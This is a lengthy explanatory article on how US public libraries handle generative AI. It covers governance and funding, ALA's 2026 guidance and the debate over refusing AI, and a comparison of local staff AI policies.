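# Public libraries and generative AI: access, teaching, policy and public oversight

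## What public libraries do and where generative AI enters

A public library serves everyone in a community and runs mostly on local taxes. In the United States, public libraries lend books, films and e-books, answer questions, hold classes and story hours, and offer computers and internet access to people who have none at home. Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound or code in response to a request. Most people know it through chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which they use by conversation. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, patrons (people who use a library, with or without a card) have brought questions about AI to library staff. Librarians have also begun to find the technology in products they already license.

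### Who governs and pays for a public library

The United States has thousands of local public library systems and no national service. A system is the legal body that runs a library, whether it has one location or ninety. Sara Goek of the Public Library Association (PLA) counts 9,217 systems in *Public Library Services for Strong Communities Report* (2026). The PLA is the public-library division of the American Library Association (ALA), the main professional body for all types of US libraries. Four in five systems have only one location.

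To count as a public library in federal statistics, a system needs an organized collection, paid staff, regular hours, premises and at least some public money. *Public Libraries Survey Fiscal Year 2023 Data File Documentation and User's Guide* (Pelczar, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives this definition and reports results from the yearly census by the Institute of Museum and Library Services (IMLS), the federal agency that funds libraries and library research. City, town and village governments run 52.9% of systems, and counties run 10.0%. Library districts, which have their own local taxes, account for 15.2%, and private nonprofit associations for 14.2%. The rest belong to school districts, tribal governments and joint bodies of several local governments, among others.

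Public libraries also get most of their money locally. In the same census, about 85% of operating revenue came from local government, 7% from the states, less than 1% from the federal government, and the rest from gifts, fees, fines and grants. The local share is higher in some states. According to the Library Research Service's *A Search Through Local Revenue Sources*, local revenue supplied around 93% of Colorado public libraries' operating money in 2023, while state and federal funds together supplied under 1%.

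So nobody is in a position to set one AI policy for American public libraries. ALA publishes guidance on AI, but it cannot bind a library. The decision usually lies with a director, a library board or a city council, and the resources behind that decision vary enormously. City systems are 6% of the total and serve 37% of the population. Suburban systems are 25% and serve 42%. The other 69% are in towns or rural areas and serve 22%. IMLS's *Public Library Trends Between FY 2018 and FY 2023* (2026) shows what the difference means for classes and events:

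| Location | Share of systems | Median programs a year | Median yearly attendance |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 6% | 1,065 | 27,434 |
| Suburb | 26% | 458 | 8,495 |
| Town | 25% | 225 | 4,049 |
| Rural | 43% | 85 | 1,038 |

The median system serves about 7,400 people with revenue of $304,265, nine public computers and the equivalent of four full-time staff. Less than one of those four full-time equivalents holds a master's degree from an ALA-accredited library program. One system, by contrast, has revenue of almost $399 million. A large system can assign someone to read AI contracts, but in a library with four staff, that person also has other duties, such as running story hour.

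### Reference, confidentiality and intellectual freedom

Reference service is help from library staff in answering a question or finding sources. *Definitions of Reference* (2021), from ALA's Reference and User Services Association, ties it to a current need, unlike classes that staff plan in advance. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction tells libraries to count walking a caller through the city's website as reference, but not helping someone make a photocopy. By the same logic, a patron who asks at the desk whether a chatbot's answer is right has asked a reference question, while a scheduled session on chatbots is instruction. The median library system handles about 2,000 reference questions a year, though roughly half of all systems estimate their figure from sample weeks.

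People often ask for something other than what they need, so a librarian asks questions to find out what they need. This is called the reference interview. The Ohio Library Council's *Module 2*, part of a course for library staff, describes it as the key to good reference work. In one example, a patron turns out to need pictures of Nevada for a school presentation. The librarian still has to find out what kind of pictures, and might ask what the patron has already found or whether the material should be current or historical. A chatbot can ask such questions too, but it commonly answers the request as typed.

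Patron confidentiality is the duty not to reveal what a patron has read, borrowed, searched for or asked. The Ohio Library Council's *Module 6* includes the example that a librarian may not tell a spouse which patron asked how to pick locks. The American Library Association's *Privacy*, a policy statement last amended in June 2025, extends the duty to reference interviews and digital interactions as well as borrowing records. Forty-eight states protect library users' records by statute, and the attorneys general of the other two have issued opinions recognizing the privacy of these records.

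Confidentiality protects intellectual freedom, the right to seek, read and express ideas without restriction, because people who fear that someone is watching what they read may stop reading it. In daily work, though, questions of intellectual freedom arise more often when librarians decide what to buy. A librarian who dislikes a popular author should still buy the author's book if it fits the library's written selection policy. The American Library Association's *Intellectual Freedom and Censorship Q & A* describes refusing out of personal objection as censorship. Choosing under a policy is selection, which every library has to do because no library can buy everything.

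### Five routes into the library

Generative AI reaches libraries by several routes, and for most of them the library is not the one who decides.

A public library has almost no say over how patrons use generative AI on their own. For example, a student asks a chatbot on a phone for books on a subject and brings the list to the desk. The student chose the tool and a company determined how it works, while the librarian sees only the list.

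The student might instead open the chatbot on one of the library's public computers. There the library can block the chatbot's website, pay for a subscription that patrons can use, or do nothing, which leaves free chatbots available like the rest of the web. Where a city's IT department runs the network, that department may decide. Blocking is in some tension with intellectual freedom, since it closes off a lawful source of information to adults who want it. It would also be incomplete, because search engines now place AI-written summaries above their ordinary results.

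Library management has, in principle, the most direct control over generative AI when staff use it for their own work. A librarian might use a chatbot to draft a flyer, summarize a report or look for sources for a patron. The director can permit or forbid this, unless the library is a city department and the city already has a rule. WebJunction, a training service for library staff, advises them in *How public libraries are teaching AI and digital literacy skills* to check for both library and municipal policies before exploring the tools. An employee with a personal account can skip that step, and the director may never learn of it.

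Embedded AI features are AI functions that a vendor chooses to add to a product the library already licenses, such as its catalogue or a database. Marshall Breeding, editor of the website Library Technology Guides, told a panel at ALA's 2026 conference that the spread of AI through such products was "inevitable" but that libraries should push to keep it optional. American Libraries' *Exercising Agency with AI* (2026) reports the accompanying advice to ask where the data flows and get the answer in writing before signing. ALA's privacy statement also calls for contracts that let the library keep ownership of user data and allow audits.

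This advice is good, but it applies when the library signs the contract, and often it doesn't. In the federal census, the median library system had 3 electronic collections of its own or through local and other cooperative agreements, and 35 through its state government or state library. A small-town director can therefore find that a familiar database now includes an AI assistant that neither the director nor the board bought. The library can then only complain to the state library, warn patrons, or stop directing them to the product.

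AI-written material can also enter the collection. An author or publisher decides whether to use AI and whether to disclose it. Library staff usually pick printed books by title, so they can decide whether to accept each one. Electronic collections frequently arrive as packages, and the federal definition allows for this: "the library may or may not select individual titles." The median system offers about 54,800 e-books and 26,500 printed volumes, and a staff of four cannot have looked at most of the e-books. A library that wants to keep AI-written books out needs a reason that its selection policy supports, such as accuracy or quality of writing. Excluding them out of dislike for the technology would come close to the personal objection that ALA treats as censorship.

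### Four roles between the public and AI

A library can give people access to AI, teach them about it, set rules for its use, and contribute to public oversight of it. These roles are easy to confuse, but a library can take on one without the others.

Access means letting people use a tool through the library when they otherwise could not, or could use only a weaker free version. Teaching aims at AI literacy, the ability to understand, judge, use or decline AI tools in an informed way. Libraries already teach this in varied ways, as WebJunction's examples show. Santa Clara's library in California held a session on AI tools for job seekers, which also covered how employers use AI in hiring. The library in Rocky River, Ohio, offered one on AI and scams, and in Canmore, Alberta, patrons learned to spot AI-made images and then took a quiz. Such teaching can build on existing services, since Goek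 found that 70.5% of US public libraries offer digital literacy and technology help for older adults. The figure is 87.6% in cities but 65.1% in towns and rural areas.

Rules can bind staff, patrons and, through contracts, vendors. Brandy McNeil, PLA's president and a deputy director at the New York Public Library, said on the same panel as Breeding that a library needs rules even if it wants nothing to do with AI. One reason to agree with her is that patrons, staff and vendors can all bring AI in without the library adopting it. Another panelist, Michael Hanegan, went further and said that disengagement "guarantees your vulnerability." He gave his mother, who often falls for deepfakes, as an example of someone who needs a library's help. That is a good argument for teaching, but not for buying a chatbot subscription. McNeil also separated the two, saying that the point was patrons' agency,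 not whether a library system adopts AI.

Public oversight of AI is how people outside AI companies learn what AI systems do and influence how they are built, bought or used. A library might contribute by hosting public discussions, recording the errors its staff find, or joining other libraries in refusing a vendor's terms. This role is the least settled of the four. A class on writing prompts teaches people a skill, but it does not give them influence over the company whose product they use.

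The roles can also conflict. The easiest way to give patrons access to generative AI is to send them to a company's website, but the company then receives questions that a librarian would have had to keep confidential.

### The precedent of public internet access

Public libraries faced a similar change when the internet arrived. In 1994 about one US public library in five had an internet connection, and a decade later nearly all did. Congress helped through the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which led to the E-rate, a program that discounts connections for schools and libraries. Librarians set up terminals, taught people to search and use email, and wrote rules on time limits and acceptable use.

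Filters, programs that block websites, caused a bitter dispute. In 1998 a federal court struck down a library board policy in Loudoun County, Virginia, that required filters on all the library's public computers. In 2000 Congress passed the Children's Internet Protection Act, which required libraries that took E-rate discounts for internet access, or certain federal grants, to use filters. The filters had to block obscene images and child pornography, as well as images "harmful to minors" when a minor was using the computer. ALA sued, arguing that filters also blocked much lawful material. A three-judge court agreed in 2002, but the Supreme Court reversed its decision the next year in *United States v. American Library Association*. Justices in the majority considered it important that an adult could ask a librarian to unblock a site or turn off the filter. Some libraries gave up the money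 and went without filters.

Much of this also applies to generative AI. Some people still cannot afford the better tools, many lack the skills, and federal money can still come with conditions on what patrons may see. In the lawsuit, librarians also acted together to contest the rules for a technology, and public oversight of AI would involve similar work for them now.

Chatbots differ from internet filters in who controls them. A filter ran on the library's own equipment or network, and a librarian could switch it off. The company behind a chatbot sets the limits on what it will answer, and no librarian can lift them for an adult who asks. Filtering was also an argument about which existing pages a patron could reach, whereas a chatbot composes a new answer each time, so two patrons with the same question may get different answers. Libraries chose to connect to the internet, and that choice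 mattered because many people had no other connection within reach. Free chatbots, however, run on any smartphone, and AI features embedded in other software appear without the library deciding to add them. E-rate discounts cover connections and network equipment but not chatbot subscriptions, so they don't help those who want a paid version.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

Professional guidelines and local policies record what librarians have committed to do, but not whether staff follow them. Privacy analysts can use laws, contracts and companies' terms to trace where a patron's question goes and who could obtain it, but these sources don't show how often anyone does.

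Surveys come closest to showing how common a practice is, but their results depend on which library systems reply (about a fifth did to PLA's 2025 survey). A percentage of libraries is also easy to misread as a percentage of people. If every city system in the country offered a paid chatbot and no other system did, 6% of systems would offer one, but 37% of the population would live in the areas they serve.

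Tests of chatbots on reference questions measure accuracy directly, but only for the models and questions tested. These limits matter because companies replace their models within months, and a researcher who types in a finished question skips the reference interview. Reports of failures, such as an invented citation that sends a patron looking for a book that does not exist, show that something can go wrong and sometimes how. They cannot be used to calculate a failure rate, because nobody counts the requests that went well.

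Access schemes provide data on costs and numbers of users. Case studies of classes should show what people learned, but only 25.5% of libraries in Goek's survey measure outcomes, while 90.2% evaluate their work with counts such as visits and attendance. There is even less evidence on public oversight, and much of the case for it rests on precedents such as the filtering suit.

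## Professional guidance on AI in libraries

Three library bodies have published detailed guidance on AI since 2025. In May 2025, the International Federation of Library Associations and Institutions (IFLA) issued questions for librarians to ask about AI. In October, the Association of College and Research Libraries (ACRL), a division of the American Library Association (ALA), published a list of AI skills for academic library staff. In June 2026, ALA's governing Council adopted *Guidance on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Libraries*, which covers libraries of every type and is the most relevant of the three documents to public libraries. These documents show what the profession asks of libraries, though a library director may never have read any of them.

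### How ALA wrote its guidance

Members of ALA's Information Technology Advisory Committee wrote a vision statement on AI and took it to the Council in 2025. The Council then set up a working group to write guidance that libraries could use in drafting their own policies. Its cochairs were Chip McAuley, a reference librarian at the public library in Hamilton Township, New Jersey, and Ed Sanchez, who heads library IT at Marquette University. Any ALA member could apply to join, as McAuley and Sanchez explain in *Artificial Intelligence Policy Working Group, Report to Council* (2026).

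The group's 30 members disagreed about AI. In American Libraries' *How ALA's AI Guidance Came Together* (2026), McAuley describes some as "incredibly against AI" and others as "incredibly for AI," with skeptics and moderates in between, and thinks this mix of views is part of why the document works. It may also be why parts of the document conflict. Nine members gave ACRL as an affiliation and only one gave PLA, but this probably understates the number of public librarians, since most of the affiliations are ALA units, not employers.

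The group released a draft in April 2026 and took comments until May 8. On the feedback form (ALA, *Guidance on Use of AI in Libraries*, 2026), members had to imagine themselves on a small team writing a library's AI policy and say whether they felt ready to start. The group then had a month to revise. On June 28 the Council adopted the revised guidance by 114 votes to none, with three abstentions, according to American Libraries' *Council II* (2026). Speakers in the discussion said that future versions should address copyright and that school librarians needed more of a voice. The Council also told the technology committee to revisit the guidance and report back at its winter sessions.

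ALA had published the April draft under the same title, so it is possible to see what the comments and revision changed:

| Subject | April draft | Text adopted in June |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing AI | No passage on refusal as a professional choice | A considered refusal is "an affirmative professional choice" |
| Versions without AI | Mostly "encourage" vendors to offer them | "Require" vendors to offer them, or document the gap and find alternatives |
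| Labor | Spread across other sections | A section of its own |
| AI-generated books | Nothing on whether to buy them | Libraries may decline those that fail local standards |
| Open-source tools | Preferred on environmental grounds | Open-source status alone is no evidence of a lower impact |
| ALA's own part | No commitment | A promise to press AI vendors directly |

The most important change concerns refusal, because the draft's introduction gave libraries "a responsibility to consider the adoption of AI tools," whereas the adopted text is about deciding "when and whether" to use them. Sanchez told American Libraries that the group was neither promoting AI nor telling libraries to refuse it. The resolution that put the guidance before the Council was less neutral, since its preamble includes a prediction that AI will become integral to many library operations. Because the adopted text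 permits both adoption and refusal, the 114 to 0 vote is weak evidence that the councilors agree about AI itself.

### How ALA wants a library to decide

ALA asks library staff to start by writing down which public service an AI tool would improve and for whom. The tool's availability does not count as a reason to adopt it. Staff then list the likely benefits, the significant risks and the safeguards. The review also has to cover staff capacity, effects on the community, and other ways of doing the job, including without AI. The library should consult the workers the tool would affect, and involve the public more widely if the tool affects patron data or a public service.

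After the review, the library can adopt the tool, restrict its use, pilot it, postpone or pause it, reject it, or withdraw it if it is already in use. ALA supports full or limited adoption if the library has written evidence that the service will benefit and that the safeguards are adequate. Refusal or removal is appropriate when the library cannot reduce the risks enough, and acceptable reasons include weak vendor controls and too few staff. The burden of proof therefore falls on adoption, since a library can refuse a tool because it could not get the evidence or had nobody to assess it. If a library cannot find out what a system does with data, it should delay, limit, refuse or stop its use.

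After a library adopts an AI tool, staff should check any feature that ranks or recommends materials to see whether some topics, authors or viewpoints have become harder to find. They should do this at launch, after major changes and on a schedule. They should also record the tool's errors and have the authority to overrule it.

ALA defines AI very broadly, including both chatbots and software that uses statistical methods to rank or recommend. If the definition is read literally, a library would have to review the relevance ranking in a catalogue it has used for years. There is a case for doing this, since ranking affects which books people notice, but it adds a lot of work to an already long procedure.

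### Protections for staff and patrons

ALA's firmest limit is that libraries should not replace reference, readers' advisory (helping patrons choose books), teaching or community support with chatbots or recommender systems. It says any time that AI saves should go into services or working conditions, not staff cuts. McAuley went further in the American Libraries interview and said that no library worker should lose a job because of AI. ALA does not define "replace," which makes its limit hard to apply. A chatbot that answers at midnight, when no librarian is on duty, replaces nobody. But if a reference librarian retires and the director leaves the post empty because the chatbot handles the easy questions, the library has replaced someone without dismissing anyone.

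Patrons should be able to reach a person for any service that uses AI. A small library could do this by putting its phone number and desk hours next to the chatbot. The harder part is keeping staff who know enough to help once patrons and colleagues are used to asking AI instead.

The guidance also includes a right to explanation, which entitles patrons to know why AI made a decision that affected them. An appendix has a narrower version, limited to decisions that "significantly affected" the person. Decisions made by simple software are easy to explain. If a program rejects an application for a library card because the address lies outside the district, a librarian can say so. Generative AI's decisions are harder to explain because even its designers cannot fully understand how it arrives at an answer, as Andrew Cox of the University of Sheffield, a coauthor of IFLA's guidance, notes in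 *Libraries and AI*, a 2026 slide presentation. A librarian could tell the patron which tool the library used and who checked the result, but not why the tool produced that result. Taken strictly, the right would therefore stop libraries from using generative AI to make decisions about patrons. That seems sensible, though ALA does not draw this conclusion.

### Demands on vendors

ALA wants libraries to ask vendors about labor practices as well as data handling. Before buying or renewing an AI tool, a library should request documents on the workers who label training data and moderate content, including their pay, protections and mental health support. It should also ask where the training data came from. If the vendor cannot supply enough documentation of ethical labor practices, the library should avoid the purchase.

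The ALA guidelines also require vendors to disclose estimates of carbon impact, the energy sources of their data centers and their water use before a library will evaluate a product. They say libraries should favor smaller models built for one task over large general ones. NISO's *ALA Releases Guidelines on Use of Artificial Intelligence in Libraries* (2026), a notice from a standards organization, highlights the environmental section as one that will interest many librarians.

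Vendors may be unable to answer questions about environmental impact. Cox cites 2025 reporting that AI companies disclosed too little for good estimates. Cox also says that a single prompt probably has very little impact, except for video, and is more concerned about the wider effects of hardware and data centers. If so, one library's chatbot would make almost no difference to the environment, and the reason to ask is that many libraries asking together might get companies to publish the figures. ALA concludes by admitting that individual libraries cannot put enough pressure on vendors alone, and commits to lobbying vendors and forming coalitions.

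### A small library and a catalogue chatbot

A hypothetical library has four full-time staff, the national median. Its catalogue vendor offers to add a chatbot that takes requests in ordinary language and suggests books.

The director could easily name a good purpose for the chatbot, such as helping patrons who leave without a book because they don't know the right search terms, or Spanish speakers who struggle with an English-language catalogue. The library could also help these patrons without AI, for example with printed subject lists or a phone number beside the search box. The chatbot might recommend a book that the library does not own, or store a question about divorce that a librarian would have kept confidential. To reduce such risks, the library could keep the ordinary search, explain what data the chatbot collects, and start it only when a patron chooses to use it.

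ALA wants "meaningful human oversight" before a library uses AI-generated content in public services, which is hard to apply to a live chatbot because it answers patrons before a librarian can check the response. ALA presumably does not mean to forbid all such chatbots, since elsewhere it sets accessibility requirements for them. A looser reading could be that staff test the chatbot first and then review a sample of its conversations, but this creates a privacy problem because staff would be reading patrons' questions.

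Next the director writes to the vendor. *AI Questions* (2025), from the Library Freedom Project, a group of library workers that campaigns on privacy, has a useful first question, which is whether the company built the tool itself and, if not, what it adds. A catalogue vendor that rents its language model from a larger company may not know who labeled the training data. Under ALA's labor section, the director should decline if the vendor has no answers on labor, even if it answers the questions about data in writing and lets the library switch the chatbot off. If the vendor can answer everything, a pilot with an end date would be reasonable. If the chatbot arrives through a state library's contract, ALA asks the director to record the problem and raise it with the state library.

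### Whether a small library could do all this

A full review would be a lot of work for a library with a staff of four. ALA lists ten things to find out about how a vendor handles data, in addition to the requests about labor and the environment. It also suggests a staff advisory group, which in a library this small would include every employee. ALA acknowledges that many school librarians work without administrative support and that guidance should allow for this, but it gives small public libraries only a general permission to adapt the practices to their staffing and level of risk.

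McAuley answers that the document is meant as "Here's what to consider," not "Here's what you do." That is a fair reply to anyone who reads it as a compulsory checklist, since the Council adopted it "as a guide" and it binds no library. But parts of the wording are much stronger than McAuley's description. For example, AI "must not replace staff judgment or accountability," and libraries "will require" vendors to offer versions without AI or else document the gap. ALA also doesn't rank its considerations, so a director with little time has to guess which to take up first. The rule on unknown data practices is probably the best choice, because it can lead to a quick decision.

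Under ALA's procedure, adopting a tool takes a small library much more work than refusing it. If directors followed the procedure closely, large city systems would adopt the tools that passed review, while many small and rural libraries would refuse the same tools because they lacked the staff to review them, not because anyone had judged that rural patrons were better off without them. The obvious remedy is for a state library or a consortium to review each product once and share the results. This also makes sense because small libraries get most of their electronic collections through such bodies. ALA (2026) has promised online training on the guidance, and PLA offers ALA's *Library AI Policy* as a template for libraries that want ready-made wording.

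### Providing access while refusing vendors

The text itself also contains the conflict between access and refusal. Under the section on equity, a library "must provide an environment where people can access" AI and should ensure that marginalized communities are not excluded from its benefits. Under the section on labor, it should avoid tools whose vendors cannot document their practices. If none of the leading AI companies can provide that documentation, the library would be required to offer access to tools it is also supposed to avoid.

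Libraries could provide access to generative AI without buying anything. Patrons can already open free chatbots on the library's public computers, and ALA, as its guidance is worded, calls for an environment rather than a subscription. But these patrons get weaker versions than people who can pay for better ones at home, and no library contract protects their data.

ALA also encourages libraries to advocate for open-source tools. But none of the big models is open, said Peter Musser, a member of the working group, who named Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT. Musser was speaking on a panel at ALA's 2026 conference, which American Libraries reported. Musser suggested working with local universities that may be building their own tools, but a library in a remote county may not have a university nearby.

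ALA does not say which duty should take priority. The duty of access is easier to defend if it means helping people reach and understand the technology than if it means supplying a particular product. A library can then turn down a vendor and still meet this duty, but some patrons will have worse tools than their neighbors. A library that refuses a vendor on these grounds should openly acknowledge this disadvantage.

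### How IFLA, ACRL and Europe's national librarians differ

In *IFLA AI Entry Point for Libraries and AI*, Cox and De Brasdefer offer reflective questions to prompt discussion and say that these are not a decision-making tool. According to the British Columbia Library Association, the document rests on the belief that librarians have a duty both to secure AI's benefits responsibly and to challenge what is harmful.

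Cox lists 14 questions. The first is what the benefits are and whether they justify the cost compared with the alternatives. Others concern accuracy, bias, privacy, jobs, environmental impact and the developer's business model. This is a far more manageable document for the library with four staff, and answering the first question might be enough to rule out the catalogue chatbot. But it has no equivalent of ALA's list of outcomes, and a director who gets 14 worrying answers still has to decide whether together they justify a refusal.

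IFLA also addresses topics that ALA mostly leaves out. One of its questions is whether the developer avoided using illegitimately accessed works. ALA mentions intellectual property only briefly, in its appendix, a gap that came up at the Council meeting. IFLA also lists a broader range of roles for libraries, including helping to develop public-interest AI and advocating for appropriate regulation. ALA mostly treats the library as a customer, although it wants library workers to speak up about data centers that harm their communities.

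ACRL wrote *AI Competencies for Academic Library Workers* (2025) for individual workers rather than institutions. It opens with five mindsets (curiosity, skepticism, judgment, responsibility and collaboration), then sets out 19 competencies under ethics, knowledge, evaluation and use. Some are specific, such as knowing that AI-writing detectors make mistakes and can be evaded. ACRL names no products, because a list would date too quickly, and rejects any obligation to adopt AI indiscriminately. However, the competencies under use include writing good prompts and experimenting with a variety of tools, so a librarian who never uses generative AI could meet the other three groups fairly well but not this one.

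AI companies want the collections of Europe's national libraries, a problem that small-town libraries don't have. In CENL (2026), a set of essays from the Conference of European National Librarians, one contributor asks whether libraries can resist money for privileged access at a time of austerity. The contributor also raises "library-washing" and asks what technology companies may gain when libraries align their heritage collections with generative AI. As a defense, the contributor proposes a network in which libraries share information, training and examples. These are one contributor's questions and not an association's rules, but they suggest that a library may supply AI companies as well as buy from them, which a checklist for buyers can miss.

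### Criticism and the argument over refusal

In *The One Rule*, Anita Coleman (2026), who uses chatbots to test and sharpen ideas, criticized ALA's April draft as too defensive. Coleman called it a good document but said it had a rich vocabulary for harm and almost none for "human flourishing", a phrase that appeared only in the appendix. Coleman also objected that the draft cited a philosopher and a dictionary but no writing by library practitioners. The first complaint still partly applies to the adopted text, which names concrete benefits, such as drafting plain-language summaries and descriptions of images for blind users, but goes into far more detail about what could go wrong.

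Other critics doubt that ALA means what it says about protecting jobs. The AI School Librarian, in *The American Library Association vs. Librarians*, pointed out that ALA had listed Librar Labs as an exhibitor at its June 2026 conference. The company's marketing described a system "intelligent enough to not need a trained librarian." At the same conference, ALA's Council adopted guidance against replacing librarians. The listing suggests that ALA had not yet applied the guidance's principles to its own exhibition hall, although renting out a booth is not an endorsement.

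The sharpest disagreement is about refusing AI. The librarian Violet Fox, quoted in Olympic College's library guide, defined AI refusal in 2025 as a spectrum that runs from not using AI at all to using it as little as possible, or simply rejecting the idea that AI is inevitable. ALA's narrower version covers a considered decision not to use a particular product, for reasons that a better product or more staff could in principle remove. It resembles ALA's distinction between selecting books and censoring them. The two versions may often lead to the same decision, because the risks that ALA accepts as grounds for refusal include labor and sustainability. Someone who objects to how companies build large models could cite those risks against almost any commercial chatbot.

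Some people who argue against refusing AI share the objections to it. Gray (2026), in *Refusing (to let go of) AI*, writes as a "deeply anti-AI librarian" who thinks that refusal will persuade few people and may leave them believing that the only choices are simple refusal and uncritical adoption. Gray prefers to have students compare how different tools respond to the same prompt and reflect on why they use them. The AI School Librarian, in *The False Choice We Keep Making About AI*, argues that harm to workers and the environment is a reason to teach about AI, and that not teaching about it favors students who already have help elsewhere.

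Like Hanegan's warning about disengagement, these arguments support teaching about AI, not buying it. ALA also separates the two. It recommends training for all staff whether or not their library adopts AI, and it includes refusal among the choices that patrons should learn to make. *Media quiteracy and the role of AI refusal in information literacy programs* (McElroy, 2026) also allows for refusal within the teaching. Whether anyone can teach a tool well without using it remains in dispute. Gray's exercises require a working chatbot, but the library does not have to pay for one.

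Many advocates of refusal write for academic libraries. Library Freedom Project (2026) has published a toolkit for academic library staff that argues from the same core values as ALA but is far more hostile to AI. The case for refusal is harder to make in a small town, where the public library may be the only place that offers free help. The toolkit also addresses what workers should do when an employer requires them to use AI, a question ALA leaves mostly open. ALA wants workers to have "meaningful input" into such decisions, which is much weaker than a right to refuse.

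## Local library policies on AI

Each library's board or director sets the AI rules for its staff. The Public Library Association's template for writing these rules, last updated on July 8, 2026, is on the American Library Association (ALA) website. The template covers only staff and is far shorter than ALA's guidance.

A library that adopted the sample clauses would forbid staff from entering names, contact details, borrowing history or other personal information into any AI tool. Staff would have to check AI output before using it, and could not present it as solely human work or rely on AI for legal advice. The library could not use AI alone to decide whom to hire, promote or discipline. Employees who broke the rules could lose their jobs.

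Some clauses need revision before other libraries copy them. The copyright clause would require staff to ensure that AI tools draw on the public domain and not on copyrighted sources, which staff cannot do with ChatGPT. The record-keeping clause cites the Illinois Freedom of Information Act, so a library outside Illinois that copied it would be citing another state's law.

### Where the wording comes from

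The Illinois clause matches one in the policy of Arlington Heights Memorial Library, in suburban Chicago. PLA lists that policy among its three models. The library's *Agenda* (2026) contains the policy's full text and a memo on how it was written. Staff worked from other libraries' policies, with help from an internal AI committee and the library's attorney. The library's director, Mike Driskell, sits on PLA's technology task force.

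Toronto, another of PLA's models, had fewer examples to draw on. Before the board considered a draft in January 2025, staff looked for other libraries' AI policies and found three, in Vancouver, Columbus and New York. They also consulted outside lawyers and a professor who studies the ethics of machine learning, according to Toronto Public Library's *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2025).

The sentence "Individual customer use of AI tools is out of scope of this policy" in Toronto's policy also appears in the *Artificial Intelligence Policy* of Vaughan Public Libraries, in a neighboring city. Several of Toronto's phrases also appear in *Artificial Intelligence*, from Schaumburg Township District Library in Illinois.

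Westmont Public Library's *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2025), also from suburban Chicago, uses nearly the same sentence as Arlington Heights's policy to define its scope. But Westmont asks employees to limit their use of AI because of its environmental impact and "limited creative abilities," whereas Arlington Heights "permits and encourages" its use.

Because of this copying, agreement among policies is weaker evidence than it looks. Twenty libraries with the same clause may have made only one decision between them. Copying is still sensible for a library with four staff, provided someone reads the copied policy.

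Eighteen state libraries also tried to pool their knowledge through the State Libraries and AI Technologies project (SLAAIT), spending six months discussing use policies, training, vendors' AI and uses such as grant writing. *State Libraries and AI Technologies Briefing Book and Final Report* describes an ongoing conversation rather than the shared product reviews that small libraries need. It also notes that federal support for libraries had become uncertain by the end of the project.

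### Seven policies compared

Nearly all libraries bar staff from giving patrons' data to AI, but they differ on exceptions. Toronto lets staff enter personal information only into tools the library has approved for that purpose. Emma S. Clark Memorial Library on Long Island allows no exceptions in its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Governance and Use Policy* (2026).

Onondaga County Public Library's *Artificial Intelligence Use Policy for Staff* (2026) covers employees of public libraries throughout the county around Syracuse, New York, regardless of who owns the device they use. They may not enter a patron's personal details into an AI tool, even if the patron asks. If a job seeker wants help with a cover letter, a librarian can demonstrate a chatbot with made-up details and explain the risks, but the job seeker has to enter their own personal details.

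Libraries disagree more about which tools staff may use. Sayville Library's *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), also from Long Island, names two Google products, Gemini and NotebookLM, and bans personal AI accounts for library work. Oscar Grady Public Library's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use Policy*, from a small library in Wisconsin, requires the director to approve each tool, and discloses at the end that ChatGPT helped to draft it. Brookfield Library's *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), from Illinois, does not list tools but is the only one of the seven policies with a rule on AI-written books.

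| Library | Who is covered | Approved tools | Disclosure | Review of output | AI-written books | Review date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Onondaga County | Staff | Set in separate procedures; free tools for non-sensitive content | Left to member libraries | Staff answer for accuracy | No rule | March 2031 |
| Toronto | Staff | Only those the library has assessed and approved | Label work "substantially" generated by AI | Before use or publication | No rule | None given |
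| Arlington Heights | Staff | No list | Never present as solely human; otherwise staff judgment | Before use or distribution | No rule | None given |
| Sayville | Staff | Gemini and NotebookLM, on library accounts | Reference answers and much published content | Check facts against other sources | No rule | None given |
| Oscar Grady | Staff | Any the director approves | Reference answers | Accuracy and sources, before use | No rule | None given |
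| Emma S. Clark | Staff, trustees, contractors, patrons | No list | Attribution "where required" | Before any official use | No rule | "Periodically" |
| Brookfield | Staff | No list | Staff may not pass off AI results as their own | "High scrutiny" for errors | Avoid buying | None given |

Toronto has the most demanding approval process. Before staff can use a tool, the library must assess its security and its effects on privacy and human rights, and it also aims to consider sustainability. A large city system can do this, but a small library could manage something closer to Sayville's rule, which a new employee can learn in a minute. But if a policy names products, the board may have to amend it whenever the library changes supplier.

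All seven policies make staff responsible for checking what AI produces. How much time AI saves depends on the task. A librarian can read a draft flyer quickly, but checking every fact in a reference answer against other sources may take as long as finding the answer without AI.

Disclosure rules are harder to apply. Sayville requires an acknowledgment when AI helps create social media posts or marketing materials, but not when staff edit AI-generated material and include it in a larger original work. Most newsletters could qualify for that exemption. The duty to disclose AI use in reference answers is clearer and more useful, because the patron is about to rely on the answer and can ask for a second source.

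Few of these libraries address ALA's firmest limit, that AI should not replace library services provided by people, though many adopted their rules before ALA's Council voted in June 2026. Several bar AI from replacing professional judgment, which is different from replacing employees. Brookfield prioritizes services delivered by its staff, and the *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* of Middletown Public Library in Rhode Island protects patrons' ability to get help directly from a person. Onondaga lets each member library decide whether supervisors may replace workers with AI.

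These documents don't show what staff do. Sayville can ban personal accounts, but it would struggle to notice an employee using one on a phone. Libraries that publish an AI policy are also unlikely to be typical. Information Today's *PLA Task Force Wrestles With the Upsides and Downsides of AI* (2026) reported that most attendees who answered a poll at a PLA town hall in January 2026 said their library had no AI policy. Surveys are a better guide to how many libraries give staff clear direction.

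### How Whitby and Lower Merion wrote their rules

The public library in Whitby, Ontario, wrote a separate AI policy, while the library in Lower Merion, a township outside Philadelphia, added AI to its existing policies. Staff from both libraries described the work in a July 2026 webinar hosted by Bibliotheca, a library vendor. Their slides are in *AI Policy in Libraries* (Moffatt, Haigh and Stamm, 2026).

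Whitby started by forming a staff working group in early 2024. A reference librarian and Shelby Moffatt, a community engagement specialist, led the group, which included both cautious and curious members. It surveyed staff in the winter of 2025 and got 46 replies. On average, respondents rated their comfort with AI at 4.8 out of 10 and their knowledge at 5.3, and 30% had used it at work. Those who hadn't used it mentioned a lack of confidence and ethical, privacy and environmental concerns.

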